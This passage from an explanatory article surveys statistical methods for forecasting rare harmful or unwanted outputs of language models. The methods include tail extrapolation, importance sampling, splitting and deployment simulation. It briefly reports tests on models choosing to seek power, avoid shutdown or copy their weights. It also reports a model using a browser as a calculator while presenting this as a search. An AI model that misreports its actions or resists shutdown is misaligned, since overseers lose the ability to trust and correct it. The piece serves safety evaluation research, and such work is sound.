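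The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the second adds any reply that fails to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. Each definition gives its own failure rate, and over billions of queries, a small difference in rates means a large difference in the number of incidents.

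### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Tests that produce no failures can still help estimate how likely failures are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries can both get safe replies in a test even if one has a 1% chance of a harmful reply and the other a 0.001% chance. The method measures these probabilities for a small set of queries and uses the highest ones to forecast the highest probabilities in a larger set.

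It first converts each probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let ψ now be the score that one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n

ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b.

It fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the resulting score back to a probability. In extreme value theory, a straight line here means a tail with a shape parameter of 0.

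Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|
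| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the value at 1,000 queries had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%. The forecast is therefore sensitive to which few risky queries happen to be in the test set.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a chosen probability, and the aggregate risk. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply:

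1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance that a model fails at least once across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. A million independent queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

In the main experiments, the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers used small samples of these, usually 100 to 1,000 queries, to forecast the results for much larger samples. To avoid sampling huge numbers of replies, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply, or of a key word in it, from the probabilities the tested model gives to each word.

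The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It gives the average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale and then converted to a factor.

| Forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 times | 330 times |

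Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been off by a factor of far more than 47. The share was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The tail method underestimated the result 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a risky model look safe.

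The probability of one specific reply understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability for any query were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether any query would exceed 50%.

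Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the general instructions a business might give the model and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

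All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. The deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because, they say, this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That may be optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extension. The method also fixes the shape of the tail in advance, and that shape mattered most in the flood-wall example.

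### Making failures more common in tests

Forecasts of this kind need good estimates of each query's elicitation probability, and direct sampling is slow when that probability is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them received at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

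Importance sampling reduced the number of samples needed by drawing them from a version of the model whose internal signals had been changed so that it misbehaved more often. The method estimated failure probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples have only a 5% chance of including even one such failure. It generally matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

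However, the check is weak for very low probabilities. At a probability of 0.0001, the 10,000 direct samples used as a reference contain only one harmful reply on average, and the comparison left out queries whose samples contained no harmful replies. Some of the published estimates are below one in a billion, far too low for those samples to confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to classify replies as harmful or not.

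Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common in a different way, which applies to models that developers have trained further to suppress a particular failure. Their method, ALE, compares the model's word probabilities before and after this training, then shifts them in the opposite direction, well past their original values. In one example, they trained a model to write a piece of security code safely, and 2,000 runs typically produced no failures. With the shifted probabilities, 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

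ALE then estimates how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the trained model:

estimated rate = rate in the altered model · e^(−s · k).

Here k is the distance back, measured in multiples of the change made by training, and s is the rate of decline, which ALE calculates from the word probabilities in the failed runs. In the example, k is 5.5 and the starting rate is 12%. The estimate would be about one in 100,000 if s were 1.7, and three times as high if s were 1.5.

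Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method worked for failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 labeled runs, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. ALE can also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same runs. This estimate was more accurate for short code that could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off for longer code that could fail in several ways. This is the same weakness as in the levee example, where the shifted simulations almost never produced a dry levee.

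### Splitting methods and the cost of an underestimate

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal signals instead of its text. In the paper's test, a random input counts as a failure if the model's top choice for the next word is a particular rare word. Each successive stage requires that word's score to be closer to the highest score.

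They tested this on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some older methods often returned exactly zero in this range, and standard measures of error can't score an estimate of zero because they divide by it or take its logarithm. Parulekar and Liu therefore introduced a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, taken from q to p.

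The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and almost five times the loss when α is 2.

The choice of α changed which method performed best. With α at 1.5, the splitting method did best on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, a simpler method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might prefer the simpler method for that reason, but it would also raise more false alarms.

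These results come from models with one to four layers, random sequences of words as inputs, and failures that consist of a single word. The reference probabilities came from 4.3 billion samples, which contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. The internal signals that the splitting method finds may not correspond to any possible input text. Parulekar and Liu say their method is "not a formal safety-certification method".

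Liu and colleagues apply splitting to text as the model generates it. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, pauses many partly written replies at intervals and groups similar ones. It copies replies in small groups and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The original model still generates every word, so the estimate is correct on average regardless of how the method groups the replies.

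The method's precision still depends on choosing good groups, however. Liu and colleagues tested it on a small story-writing model, looking for toxic stories with a probability of about 0.0000124. The most efficient version gave an average estimate of 0.0000129 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.00002, larger than the probability itself, so a single run could be far off. The researchers calculated that direct sampling would need only about twice as many samples for the same precision. A version that grouped replies only by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling.

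A clearer advantage is that the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. When the researchers broadened their definition of a toxic story, the reference probability rose to 0.000289. The weighted ensemble versions gave estimates between 0.000285 and 0.00033 from the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.000121, because its model had been altered to target the original, narrower kind of failure.

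The published results for Llama-3.1-8B are also better than those of the importance-sampling method, but the failures were much more common, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. These results are weak evidence of how well the method would measure a one-in-ten-million failure in a large model.

### How far direct sampling has confirmed the estimates

Most of these methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only prompts and replies. They looked for extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing time. They used a smaller language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, then used a splitting method to search for prompts that produced longer or more repetitive replies.

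Eshra and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produced at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for about 0.034% of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 for about 1.3%. They also compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and in each case the average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons and say the study does not validate estimates of much rarer events.

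Checking an estimated failure rate of one in ten million to within about 10% would take a billion direct samples, because it requires about 100 failures. A developer who could run that many would not need the estimator. The tests on small models show that the mathematics can work at such low probabilities, but a large model may fail in ways that a small one doesn't.

The black-box estimates also depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Of the prompts generated from the Nemotron-9B model's own vocabulary, 54.5% led to extremely long replies, compared with 0.93% of those generated from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

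### When the queries change

Even small changes in a request's wording can affect the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and predicted them well. They split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could fall in both parts, which made this easier than predicting the response to new topics.

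Using real conversations is one way to get a realistic distribution. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last reply from recent conversations and has the new model write another. The company tested it on about 1.3 million conversations with models in its GPT-5 series. The median forecast of how often a type of misbehavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5.

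This is still direct sampling, so it can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could happen nearly 12,500 times a day.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues separate forecasting errors caused by changed queries from those caused by an unrealistic test environment. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

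For fairly common failures, changes in users' queries between model versions had only a moderate effect. But the data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. OpenAI also warns that past conversations may not match future ones after a major product change or the release of a new tool.

Attackers can change the rate much more, because they look for queries that work and then repeat them. If a share s of queries comes from attackers, the overall failure rate is

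(1 − s) · rate for ordinary queries + s · rate for attackers' queries.

Suppose ordinary queries fail once in ten million, but one query in 100,000 comes from an attacker who has found a wording that works 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million, so a billion queries produce 1,100 failures instead of 100. A random sample of 10,000 queries from this mixture would have a 90% chance of containing no attacks. If attackers find the wording only after the model's release, no sample of earlier queries will contain it.
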